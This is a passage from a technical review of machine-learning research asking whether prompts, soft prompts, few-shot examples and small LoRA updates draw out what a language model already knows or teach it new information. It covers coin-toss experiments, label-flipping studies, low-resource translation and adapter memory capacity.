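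### Testing the limits on small networks

Genewein and colleagues trained two kinds of network, both with a width of 128, on sequences of 100 tosses from coins with random biases. One was a transformer with a single attention layer and four heads. The other was an LSTM, an older design that reads one token at a time and carries forward an internal state of fixed size. The researchers then adapted the networks to each target using sequences of 50 tosses, repeated this ten times per method, and tested the results on 2,048 sequences of 200 tosses. They measured regret, the total extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the coin's bias.

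They compared four ways of choosing a six-position prefix:

- an exhaustive search of all 64 possible runs of six tosses
- trained blends of the heads and tails tokens, with shares that add up to one
- trained pairs of unrestricted numbers in place of the tokens
- a soft prompt of six trained vectors with 128 numbers each

They also tried five kinds of weight tuning: the input embedding, the output layer, both together, all the weights, and a rank-4 LoRA update to the transformer's attention matrices.

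For the single coin with a bias of 0.2, the soft prompt reached optimal prediction on both networks. No other prefix did, not even the best of the 64 hard prompts. The soft prompt's performance declined only slightly between 50 and 200 tosses. Most of the weight-tuning methods also did very well. The theory predicts that some hard prompt would be good enough, but only if it is long. Six trained vectors could make the network behave as if it had far more evidence than six tosses provide.

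On the two-coin mixture, no prefix reached the optimum. The soft prompt improved on the unadapted model, but lengthening it to 25 vectors made little difference. Full weight tuning did reach the optimum, as did LoRA on the transformer and two of the embedding-tuning variants on the LSTM. These solutions also worked on sequences longer than the 50 tosses used in tuning.

The failure fits the one-peak argument, but that argument is about ordinary tokens given to an ideal predictor. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not strictly cover soft prompts, whose vectors don't correspond to any possible sequence of tosses. The only evidence that the limit also applies to soft prompts is therefore experimental.

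The transformer's results may have another cause, since a prefix scales down each attention head's response to the text. To predict a known coin, the model must ignore the tosses, and a prefix can make it do so by taking nearly all the attention. The two-coin target often requires a stronger response to the tosses than the pretrained model gives. After six heads and four tails, for example, the target probability of heads is 0.76, but the pretrained model predicts 0.58. A later feed-forward layer could strengthen the response, so the scaling does not prove that a prefix must fail. The scaling also cannot explain the LSTM's failure, because an LSTM of this kind has no attention heads.

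### Soft prompts on untrained networks

Genewein and colleagues also trained soft prompts for a transformer with random weights. With six vectors, the transformer came close to optimal prediction on both the two-coin mixture and coins of every bias. For coins of every bias, the optimum is Laplace's rule, which requires the network to keep adjusting to the tosses it sees. Performance fell quickly beyond 50 tosses, so the prompt had not produced a counting rule that works at any length. LoRA was very effective on the same untrained transformer. Soft prompts had very little effect on the untrained LSTM, although their training was slow and may not have finished.

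The Bayesian account cannot explain the transformer's success. A network with random weights has learned no prior over coins, so the soft prompt was not shifting probability between tasks learned in pretraining. Genewein and colleagues conclude that "relatively complex in-context algorithms are easily available in the untrained net". In that sense, the prompt still brings out a computation that the random weights make possible, but those weights make a vast number of computations possible, much like the universal networks in which a prompt can select any function. The prompt's vectors hold 768 numbers, or about 12,000 bits at 16 bits each, which is more than enough to specify a rule for predicting coins. Since training on coin data set those numbers, it is more natural to say that the prompt taught the network most of what it needed for the task.

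This also makes a soft prompt's success weaker evidence than a hard prompt's that the model learned an ability in pretraining, especially on a task as simple as predicting coin tosses. A hard prompt works only if the model responds usefully to ordinary text, whereas a soft prompt can also work by pushing the network into internal states that no text produces.

### From coin models to language models

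Genewein and colleagues present the coin experiments as educational and do not claim that the Bayesian view explains everything about prompting. A large language model may depart from the Bayesian ideal because of limited data, limited capacity, imperfect training or unfamiliar inputs. Nobody knows the model's distribution of pretraining tasks, so it is hard to say whether a given task is substantially new to it. They argue that the ideal still matters because models should move closer to it as they improve.

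In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) looked for the same behaviour in real language models by showing them coin tosses as text. Every model they tested was initially biased towards heads. Models without instruction training gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% even when the prompt stated a different bias. Showing sample tosses worked better than stating the bias. Three tosses brought an 8-billion-weight Llama model noticeably closer to the right distribution, but even 100 did not close the gap. The researchers attribute most of the error to poor priors, since the models' updates were broadly Bayesian. Bayesian updating fit the models' predictions better when older tosses were given less weight, although an ideal predictor for a coin with a fixed bias would weight every toss equally.

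*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compared the predictions of seven models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, with Laplace's rule over 100 tosses. The predictions usually moved in the right direction, but those of smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while those of larger models often went too far towards 0 or 1. The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may behave differently.

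Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a stricter test. A Bayesian predictor's current prediction must equal the average of its possible predictions after the next toss, weighted by the probability it gives each outcome. Under Laplace's rule, for example, the predicted probability of heads after one head is 2/3. Another head would raise it to 3/4 and a tail would lower it to 1/2, and the weighted average is (2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3. Falck and colleagues found that language models violated this property and that their uncertainty did not shrink with more data as it should. They concluded that the Bayesian hypothesis is false. These results count against an exact reading of the hypothesis but are compatible with the looser claim that examples move a model's predictions roughly as evidence should.

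Wenliang and colleagues looked for similar patterns in film reviews, using GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt that best predicted positive or negative reviews did not always express the same sentiment as the reviews. They rarely identified the best of their candidate prompts with 250 reviews, and needed about 1,700 for a 50% chance of finding it. They, too, warn that coin sequences are a drastic simplification of language. But if the best prompt for a real model can look wrong for its task, that is one more reason not to conclude much from the failure of several sensible prompts.

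Departures from the Bayesian ideal can also help a model with new tasks. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) reports experiments in which transformers pretrained on a fixed, finite set of linear functions had to infer a function from examples in the prompt. When the set was small, the transformers behaved like the Bayesian average over it. When it was large, they could also learn functions outside the set. An exact average over the set would have been the best predictor for the pretraining data, but it would have ruled out these new functions. Xie and colleagues' networks may have failed on new concepts partly because they were pretrained on only five.

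Genewein and colleagues suggest that for the largest models it may be better to think of a mixture over programs, some of which are themselves learning algorithms. On this view, a model that learns a new function from examples is still selecting a general method for fitting functions that it acquired in pretraining. The prompt elicits that method and also supplies the particular function. The Bayesian account can describe a prompt that does both, so one can accept it without claiming that prompts only elicit.

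## Whether few-shot examples teach a large model anything new

According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a few examples in a prompt activate the right part of the knowledge stored in a model's weights. Its example is a list that pairs "the sea" with "la mer" and "the window" with "la fenêtre", then ends with "cheese". A model that answers "fromage" already knew the word, so the pairs only had to show that the task was translation.

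Other prompts contain information the model cannot have had. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) describes tests that fill a long prompt with questions labelled with numbers. In one test, questions to an online bank fall into 77 categories, and only the examples show which number stands for which category. There are $77!$ ways to number the categories, so even a model that already knows them needs about 376 bits of information to identify the right numbering.

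### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish two ways in which a model can use examples. In task recognition, it identifies a familiar task from the example inputs and the set of labels, then applies what it learned in pretraining. In task learning, it picks up a new relation between inputs and labels from the way the examples pair them. If a model only recognises tasks, the pairing makes no difference:

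$$P(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = P(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

Film reviews together with the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest that the task is to judge sentiment, even if every review has the wrong label. Researchers can therefore separate recognition from learning by changing the labels. With enough examples, the two make different predictions:

| Labels in the examples | A model that only recognises the task | A model that learns the pairing |
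|---|---|---|
| Correct | Gives the true labels | Gives the true labels |
| Random | Still gives the true labels | Guesses |
| Flipped | Still gives the true labels | Gives the flipped labels |
| Arbitrary symbols | Guesses | Gives the right symbols |

A model that does some of each should fall between the two columns.

### Experiments with changed labels

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight models, each with 1 to 12 billion weights, on prompts whose examples had flipped labels. An 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model classified 90.4% of film reviews correctly without examples and 92.5% with eight correctly labelled examples. With eight flipped labels, 47.4% of its answers matched the true labels and 52.6% matched the flipped ones. Krishna Kumar concludes that examples refine what a model already associates with label words but cannot redefine those words.

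The result does not support so strong a conclusion. A model that only recognised the task would have stayed near 90%, but this one fell to the level of guessing. On sentiment tasks, one flipped example lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, so the effect was also still growing when the experiment stopped. Krishna Kumar also stresses that the semantic override rate was exactly zero, but this measure counts answers that match both the true label and its flipped version, which no answer can do.

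Two other recent studies found that models do adopt flipped labels. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) repeated a test from a 2024 study by Agarwal and colleagues, in which a model has to learn flipped sentiment labels for financial texts. The model learned them, but it needed substantially more examples than it did to adopt a persona. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model tested, including some with little more than a billion weights, improved on flipped labels after seeing flipped examples. However, a model can improve on flipped labels just by switching from its old answers to random guesses.

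The idea that labels hardly matter goes back to Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion weights, on 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. Random labels typically lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points compared with correct ones, with an average of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered it more, by 3 to 16 points in most settings. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing the kind of text, the possible labels and the format.

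Flipped labels gave a different result in larger models. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples per class and scored their answers against the true labels. When every label in the examples was flipped, the average score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, compared with the 9.7% it would have scored by reversing all its usual answers. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance.

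Instruction tuning, which trains a model on tasks phrased as instructions, made models less likely to follow flipped examples. Google's PaLM scored as low as 31% with flipped examples, but its instruction-tuned versions did not score below random guessing. This may partly explain Krishna Kumar's result, because the Llama model was also instruction-tuned and was given only 8 examples, compared with 32 in a two-class task here.

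Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion weights scored close to chance, while the one with 540 billion scored much higher.

Pan and colleagues measured recognition and learning in the same models, using 16 datasets and models with 350 million to 175 billion weights. To measure recognition, they used random labels. With only eight examples, the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above guessing, and neither larger models nor more examples raised the scores much. To measure learning, they used numbers as labels and reassigned them for each prompt. Small models did poorly, but scores rose steeply with model size and, in large models, with the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and an OPT model with 66 billion weights did as well with numbers as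 with ordinary labels.

These results are good evidence that large models use the pairing of inputs and labels, but the models had to learn very little from it. Once a model has recognised that the examples differ in sentiment, learning whether 0 or 1 means "positive" takes only one bit of information. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might connect the new labels to concepts from pretraining, and that this could count as an advanced form of recognition.

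### A task the model cannot have seen

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, designed a task that could not have been in the pretraining data. The model had to identify which of two co-authors of the paper had written a private message. All but one of the models they tested did better than guessing, and the LLaMA-2 models improved as they saw more examples. A model presumably already represents features of style such as length, punctuation and tone. But it could learn which features belonged to which person only from the examples, so the prompt supplied part of the task's structure.

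Kossen and colleagues also repeated the experiment with random labels, measuring both accuracy and the probability of the correct label. For the 70-billion-weight LLaMA-2 model, random labels made the results worse on all nine tasks. On film reviews, the average log probability of the correct label fell by 0.51, which corresponds to multiplying the probability by about 0.6. This effect may not show up in accuracy, because a fall from 0.95 to 0.57, for example, would not change the model's answer. Kossen and colleagues add that Min and colleagues used only 16 examples in most tests and included only one model with more than 20 billion weights.

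With flipped labels, the models' accuracy rose above chance, but their certainty levelled off below what it was with ordinary labels. Kossen and colleagues concluded that examples cannot fully overcome preferences from pretraining. An ideal Bayesian learner, by contrast, would eventually learn the flipped labels if given enough consistent examples.

The models also gave more weight to recent examples. When correct examples came first and an equal number of flipped ones followed, the models leaned towards the flipped labels, and when the order was reversed they leaned towards the correct ones. This could itself make performance level off. If each example counted 2% less than the one after it, 1,000 examples together would have only 50 times the weight of the last one.

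### Hundreds of examples

Current models accept much longer prompts than the models in those experiments, but adding examples does not always help. In *AdapShot* (2026), an 8-billion-weight Llama model scored 76% on science questions with 256 examples and 73% with 512. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports that performance dropped sharply beyond 900 examples, even in the larger models. The models may have had trouble with long prompts, so these declines do not show that the extra examples contained nothing useful.

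What a model can learn from examples in its prompt depends on the task. In *AdapShot*, a 3-billion-weight Llama model scored only 23% on trivia questions when its prompt contained 1,024 examples. This is unsurprising, because the answer to one trivia question rarely gives the answer to another. The model can pick up the format from the examples, but it has to get the facts from its weights.

Classifying images is different, because each example gives more detail about where one category ends and another begins. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that a prompt with many examples raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on satellite images by 38 points over no examples and by 31 points over ten. Ten examples should be enough to show what the task is, so most of the gain beyond ten probably came from learning how these categories look. Gemini and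 OpenAI's GPT-4o each gained an average of 17 points across all the datasets. That average uses the best number of examples for each dataset, so it is somewhat larger than the gain a user could expect.

The change in scores as examples are added therefore roughly indicates what the examples contribute. If a few are enough, the model has probably used them to identify a task it had already learned. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, for instance, three examples did as well as fine-tuning on 5,000. Min and colleagues likewise found little improvement beyond eight examples, and suggested that more examples mainly help a model learn the relation between inputs and labels.

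There is less evidence of this kind of learning on harder tasks. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) notes that earlier studies of prompts with many examples mostly tested classification that needs little reasoning. *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (2024) found that adding examples steadily improved Gemini's performance on tasks that depend on knowledge, but not on some that depend on reasoning.

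de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that few-shot prompting fits the mathematical definition of learning but is limited in how well it generalises to unseen tasks. In a large set of experiments that controlled for memorisation and the wording of prompts, models picked up regularities in the examples and were sensitive to shifts in the kind of data. A model can thus learn something from a prompt without learning a rule that holds beyond inputs like the examples.

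### A language from one book

A language almost absent from the pretraining data is a stronger test, because a model needs far more new information to translate it than to learn a set of labels. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reviews a study by Hus and Anastasopoulos (2024) of 16 languages. When the prompt contained dictionary entries and a full grammar book, models translated from languages such as Chuvash, Dogri and Kalamang into English at a level the review calls "almost usable".

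Tanzer and colleagues introduced this test in 2023 with Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua. Kalamang has about 200 speakers, and its first grammar appeared in 2022, according to slides by Aycock, Stap and colleagues for *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*. The benchmark provides that grammar, a word list and 375 pairs of Kalamang and English sentences (*Cartridges*, 2025). Tanzer and colleagues claimed that a model could learn to translate Kalamang from such materials in its prompt.

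In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024), Aycock and colleagues count over 1,000 translated example sentences in the 500-page grammar book. They separated these from the book's explanations and measured translation quality with chrF++, a score out of 100 for overlap with a reference translation. Adding the explanations to the sentence pairs raised the score by 0.7 points for translation into Kalamang and lowered it by 0.3 for translation into English, but neither difference was significant. Removing the sentence pairs lowered the score by up to 8 points. They found similar results for Nepali and Guarani.

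This reply weakens the claim that a model can study a grammar and apply its rules, but not the claim that a prompt can teach, because the sentence pairs are also part of the prompt and the model could hardly have known the Kalamang words in them. The model seems to learn vocabulary and patterns from examples much better than rules from descriptions. If so, the model with a textbook imagined earlier would learn mostly from the book's sample sentences.

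Other evidence on explanations is mixed. *Prompt and circumstance* (2025) cites a study by Court and Elsner in which grammar passages did not improve translations, even when chosen by hand for their relevance. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) gives an example from Manchu in which a grammar passage did help. A model given a short excerpt about the accusative wrote "go to the water", but it correctly wrote "go by water" when given a longer excerpt explaining that this case can mark a means of travel. One example cannot show how often this happens, but it suggests that models can sometimes apply a written rule.

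### Examples compressed into a vector

Researchers have also looked inside models to see what the examples do. Suppose a prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", and ends with "up" followed by an arrow. Hendel and colleagues (2023) took the model's internal vector at such a final arrow and inserted it while the model processed a new word without any examples. The model could then often perform the same task. They called the inserted vector a task vector. Todd and colleagues (2023) found similar vectors at about the same time and called them function vectors.

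If a vector made from these pairs gets the model to answer "slow" for "fast", "slow" must have come from the weights, since it was not in the prompt. For tasks like this, task vectors are good evidence that the examples select a computation the model can already do.

Task vectors are weaker evidence about few-shot prompting in general. A vector of 4,096 numbers can hold far more than the 376 bits needed to number the bank's 77 categories, so it could contain new information as well as select a task. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), which studied how these vectors form in small transformers trained from scratch, suggests using one as a soft prompt that compresses the whole context. But a soft prompt can either elicit or teach, so the comparison does not show which a task vector does. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a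 weighted sum of contributions from the individual examples, which would also allow it to carry some information specific to them.

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that different attention heads contribute to recognising a task and to learning it. The recognition heads move the model's internal vector towards the set of possible labels, and the learning heads turn it towards the correct label within that set. When the researchers disabled the recognition heads, the model could no longer recognise the task. Disabling the learning heads mainly reduced its accuracy.

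The same study attributes ordinary task vectors to the recognition heads. But when the researchers built vectors from each group of heads, those from the learning heads had more effect on open-ended text, while those from the recognition heads were crucial for classification with fixed labels. A task vector's success in classification therefore does not prove that examples only help a model recognise tasks.

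### New information and the ability to use it

Removing the prompt's content is a clearer test of whether it supplied information. *CL-bench* (2026) gives models tasks that depend on material written or chosen by experts, much of it unavailable on the public internet. According to *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), the benchmark has 1,899 tasks, with contexts that average 10,400 tokens. GPT-5.1, the best model on the benchmark, solved only 0.9% of 1,000 of these tasks when tested without their contexts. A low score is expected, because a model can't apply unfamiliar rules without seeing them, but it does show that the model wasn't solving most of these tasks from memory.

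However, the model's general ability to turn that material into answers comes largely from pretraining. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) searched pretraining text for pairs of phrases that follow similar templates within the same context window. When they removed this structure from the training data, accuracy with few-shot prompts fell by 51%, compared with 2% when they removed text at random. Ordinary text seems to teach a model to continue patterns, and a few-shot prompt applies that ability to a pattern the user chooses.

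Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, argue that pretraining data with many rare and extreme cases help a model select the right task when conditions change, but make it generalise less well from a few examples.

A model may fail to use information in its prompt, so a low score does not by itself show that the context lacked the necessary information. *CLBench-V* (2026), a benchmark with images and long documents, therefore separately tests finding evidence in the context, applying new information, and learning new knowledge that the model must combine and transfer. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, twelve methods for improving performance on CL-bench did little better than placing the full context in the prompt.

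*Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) used reinforcement learning to make a model better at using the language resources in its prompt. If the improvement carries over to another unseen language, then training has stored a better method for using dictionaries and examples in the model's weights, but the model still needs the prompt to supply the new language's words.

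## What small weight updates can add

Fine-tuning can store new vocabulary and facts in the weights, so they do not have to stay in the prompt. The argument that prefixes mostly select or combine existing skills depends on a restriction that does not apply to weight updates, so it does not extend to even very small ones.

### Redirecting attention with LoRA

In the lowest layer where it acts, a prefix leaves the ratios between a head's content shares unchanged. A rank-1 LoRA update to the query matrix adds the product of a trained column $b$ and a trained row $c^\top$. If everything else stays frozen, the new score and the new ratio of two shares are

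$$q'_i \cdot k_j = (x_i W_q + x_i b\,c^\top) \cdot k_j = q_i \cdot k_j + (x_i b)(c \cdot k_j)$$

$$\frac{a'_{ij}}{a'_{il}} = \frac{a_{ij}}{a_{il}}\,\exp\left[\frac{(x_i b)\;c \cdot (k_j - k_l)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right]$$

The exponent would be zero with a prefix, but here it depends on the query position and both positions being compared. For example, an exponent of −1.83 would reduce a ratio of 2.5 to 0.4.

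Such updates can also create the preference for equal digits that would help with the double histogram, the counting task that prefixes failed to learn. A rank-1 update can do this for only two digits, because it adds most to the score of the digit with the largest $c \cdot k_j$ when $x_i b$ is positive, and the digit with the smallest when it is negative. A rank-2 update adds the dot product of two trained two-dimensional vectors, one for each position. If training places the eight digits at 45-degree intervals around a circle, a match adds 1 to the score and a neighbouring digit adds 0.71. With these additions multiplied by ten, a matching digit gets about 19 times as much attention as a neighbouring one, assuming equal pretrained scores and frozen keys that keep the digits distinguishable. A small LoRA update can therefore add a relation between positions that the head did not have.

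### The rank needed to imitate another network

Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, calculated what rank is enough for a LoRA-adapted network to match a target network exactly. They began with networks that only multiply by matrices. If a frozen network has two layers, updates $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ change the product of its matrices by

$$(W_2 + \Delta_2)(W_1 + \Delta_1) - W_2 W_1 = W_2 \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 (W_1 + \Delta_1)$$

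Each term on the right has rank at most $R$, the rank of the updates, so the whole change has rank at most $2R$. With $L$ layers the limit is $RL$. Low-rank updates to many layers can therefore add up to a high-rank change, and they can turn the frozen product into any target matrix that differs from it by a matrix of rank at most $RL$.

To extend this to networks with ReLU functions, Zeng and Lee set some of the biases so high that the ReLUs receive only positive numbers, which they leave unchanged. A group of $M$ frozen layers can then imitate a single layer of the target. The rank is sufficient if

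$$R \ge \max_i\; \frac{\operatorname{rank}\big(\overline{W}_i - \prod_{l \in P_i} W_l\big)}{M}$$

Here $\overline{W}_i$ is the matrix of the target's layer $i$, and $P_i$ is the group of frozen layers that imitates it. If the width is 16, the frozen network has four layers and the target has two, then $M$ is 2 and a rank of 8 is enough. In Zeng and Lee's experiments, the error was close to zero at this rank. A lower rank was enough when they had pretrained the frozen network on the target's data.

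The theorem also holds for frozen networks with random weights, which have no existing ability to elicit. But the updates then need about twice as many trained numbers as the target has weights, which is enough to specify every weight in the target. In this example, leaving out the biases, the updates need 1,024 numbers and the target has 512 weights. LoRA can therefore teach in principle, but the theorem does not show that a small update can teach a large skill.

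For transformers, Zeng and Lee proved that a rank of half the width is enough to match any target transformer of the same size, with nearly all the updates in the attention matrices. In the example model, that means a rank of 2,048. An update of this rank to a square matrix has 16.8 million trained values, as many as the matrix itself. The proof assumes that the bias terms can be trained and that certain matrices are invertible, which random matrices almost always are. It also leaves out skip connections, which add a layer's output to its input and are used in standard transformers. The theorems show that suitable updates exist, but not that training will find them.

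### How many facts fit in an adapter

Measurements of storage show how much a small update can hold. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters on sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from a set of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704, and knowledge of language does not help to predict it. If the adapted model gives sequence $x$ the probability $p(x)$, the number of memorised bits is

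$$m(x) = \max\big(0,\; 704 + \log_2 p(x)\big)$$

A model that gives a sequence a probability of $2^{-100}$, for example, has memorised 604 bits of it. As a check, Tan and colleagues scored 1,024 random sequences that they had not used in training, and always measured less than 0.25 memorised bits per sequence. They added training sequences until the total memorised bits stopped rising. The table gives their results for a transformer with 2.2 million weights after 256,000 training steps.

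| What they trained | Trained numbers | Bits per trained number |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA, rank 16, all matrices | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA, rank 5, feed-forward matrices | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA, rank 8, attention matrices | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| LoRA, rank 1, all matrices | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| Soft prompt, 190 vectors | 36,000 | 0.19 |

The soft prompt stored about a sixteenth as much as LoRA updates of the same size, though Tan and colleagues tested this only once. Their LoRA results are similar to earlier estimates they cite for whole networks. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that models store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and Morris and colleagues measured about 3.6 bits per parameter for random sequences.

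The rank-8 LoRA in this report's first table trains 4.2 million numbers in the example model's query and value matrices. At 2 bits each, they could hold about 8.4 million bits, enough for roughly 250,000 random ten-digit catalogue numbers or 14 textbooks of 600,000 bits each. But Tan and colleagues measured only 0.53 bits per trained number for attention updates in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained language model with half a billion weights. At that rate, the LoRA would hold about 67,000 catalogue numbers. Their training run lasted only 16,000 steps, so longer training might have stored more.

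Tan and colleagues also tested whether this storage depends on pretraining. A rank-16 update stored 2.80 bits per trained number on a pretrained network but only 0.71 on one with random weights, because the random network's outputs were too small to give any token a probability above about 2%. When they added one trainable number to multiply the outputs, the random network stored 3.23 bits and the pretrained one 2.96. Pretraining therefore gave the update no extra room for arbitrary information. The sequences came from the update, which could store them even in a network with no existing knowledge of language.

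Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, found the same kind of limit with more familiar content. They trained LoRA updates with ranks from 2 to 1,024 on two language models with about 8 billion weights each, using invented names and phone numbers and false statements such as "Paris is in Italy". Higher ranks stored more, but at any given rank accuracy fell once there were too many entries. To store the false statements, the updates had to replace facts learned in pretraining, so they did more than bring out existing knowledge.

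These limits also depend on how researchers organise the training. A single large LoRA update could not reliably store a phone book of 64,000 tokens, but accuracy stayed high when Back and colleagues divided the entries among several small updates with the same total number of trained values. The large update therefore failed for some reason other than having too few trained values. However, the small updates had an advantage, because the researchers always activated the right one for each question.

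### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Early evidence suggested that LoRA was worse at learning than full fine-tuning. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on programming and mathematics, using about 100,000 pairs of prompts and responses in one setting and about 20 billion tokens of ordinary text in another. Models trained with LoRA learned less of the new material but also forgot less of what they could do before.

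*LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 report from Thinking Machines Lab, gave two conditions under which LoRA matches full fine-tuning. The updates must cover all layers, especially the feed-forward ones, and there must be enough trained values to store the information in the data. The researchers trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction-following and reasoning datasets, with ranks from 1 to 512. For each setup, they tried a range of learning rates, which set the size of each training step.

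High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning reduced the loss at almost the same pace. Lower-rank LoRA kept up at first, then fell behind after a number of steps that depended on the rank. It kept learning after reaching its apparent capacity, but each further step reduced the loss less.

A rough calculation shows why LoRA could fall behind on 20 billion tokens. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that typical training text contains about one bit of information per token, so 20 billion tokens would contain about 20 billion bits. A rank-256 update to all layers of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 has 0.70 billion trained values, which can hold about 1.4 billion bits at 2 bits each. A dataset of 100,000 pairs of 1,000 tokens each would contain only about 100 million bits, which would fit in a rank-32 update. This method overestimates the capacity needed, because a model can improve on new text without memorising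 all of its training data.

Earlier comparisons may have disadvantaged LoRA in other ways. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so using the same rate for both would favour one of them. The original LoRA paper recommended updating only the attention matrices, and many later papers did the same. But on Llama 3.1, a rank-256 attention update did worse than a rank-128 feed-forward update, even though both had about 250 million trained values. Tan and colleagues likewise found that feed-forward updates stored more information than attention updates of the same size.

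LoRA still performed worse than full fine-tuning in some settings with large batches, where each training step uses many examples, and a higher rank did not help. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that even when the two methods perform equally well, they produce weight matrices with very different internal structures.

### Teaching a model new documents

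Testing a model on facts it could not have learned in pretraining makes it easier to show that an adaptation teaches. *Where Should a Document Live* (Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of giving the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model access to documents it did not know. These included fictional patient records, research papers, stories, company earnings reports and technical support notes.

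Rakotonirina and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each document. A language model wrote questions about the document, and Qwen3 answered them with the document in its prompt. They then trained the adapter so that Qwen3 would give each next token the same probability without the document in its prompt. In the main test, they always supplied the adapter for the right document. The table gives the scores for two kinds of document and the average for all five kinds.

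| Where the document goes | Patient records | Earnings reports | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 37.5 | 2.9 | 24.9 |
| Full text in the prompt | 87.4 | 66.8 | 73.6 |
| Trained keys and values (Cartridges) | 81.1 | 62.7 | 70.6 |
| Compressed keys and values (Compaction) | 87.7 | 66.4 | 73.4 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 75.3 | 49.0 | 64.5 |
| Adapters, bottleneck 512 | 74.8 | 44.1 | 62.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 69.0 | 41.6 | 59.8 |

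The earnings reports provide the clearest evidence of teaching. The model had to find figures in a report and use them in a formula, and it almost always failed without the document. With LoRA, it got nearly half the questions right. The patient records are weaker evidence, because the questions were multiple-choice and the unadapted model already scored 37.5%, compared with 20% for chance.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, yet it had the lowest average of the trained methods, so the low rank of LoRA updates cannot explain why weight-based methods did worse than the prompt. LoRA and adapters also stopped improving beyond a certain size. Rakotonirina and colleagues link part of full fine-tuning's poor result to forgetting, since it did worst on tasks with strict answer formats.

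On average, Cartridges, which are trained prefixes, taught the model more than any of the weight-based methods. Even at a hundredth of the original length, about 117 positions for an average patient record, they scored 77.3% on those questions. Compaction, which computes a shorter set of keys and values from the document, fell to 46.5% at that length. But Cartridges, unlike LoRA, also caused forgetting, lowering the model's scores on unrelated tests by 6%, and by 13% on coding.

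Combining documents was much harder with LoRA. When Rakotonirina and colleagues averaged the updates for retrieved documents, accuracy on questions about stories fell from 70.8% with one document to 44.2% with ten, close to the 43.6% reached without any document. Averaging ten updates reduces each to a tenth of its strength, which may be too weak for the model to use the information stored in it.

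Training on new facts can also be slow. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues found that models learned examples containing new facts much more slowly than examples consistent with their existing knowledge. An adapter that fails to learn new facts in a short training run may therefore learn them in a longer one. As the models in the study eventually learned the new facts, they also became more likely to give false answers.

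Rüdiger and Raschka (2026), in *MiCA Learns More Knowledge Than LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning*, argue that the choice of which directions in a weight matrix to update matters. They break each matrix into directions ordered by how strongly it acts along them. Their method, MiCA, fixes one of LoRA's two thin matrices to the weakest output directions and trains only the other. They reason that the strong directions already hold general knowledge, while the weak ones may have more room for new information.

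The first test used ten OpenAI blog posts from May and June 2024, along with paraphrases, and 300 multiple-choice questions. Llama 2, whose training data ended in July 2023, scored 56.2% before adaptation, 58.3% with LoRA and 61.3% with MiCA. The corresponding scores for Qwen2.5 were 72.9%, 73.9% and 75.6%. Both models scored high before adaptation, so they could probably answer many of the questions from general knowledge or by ruling out implausible options.

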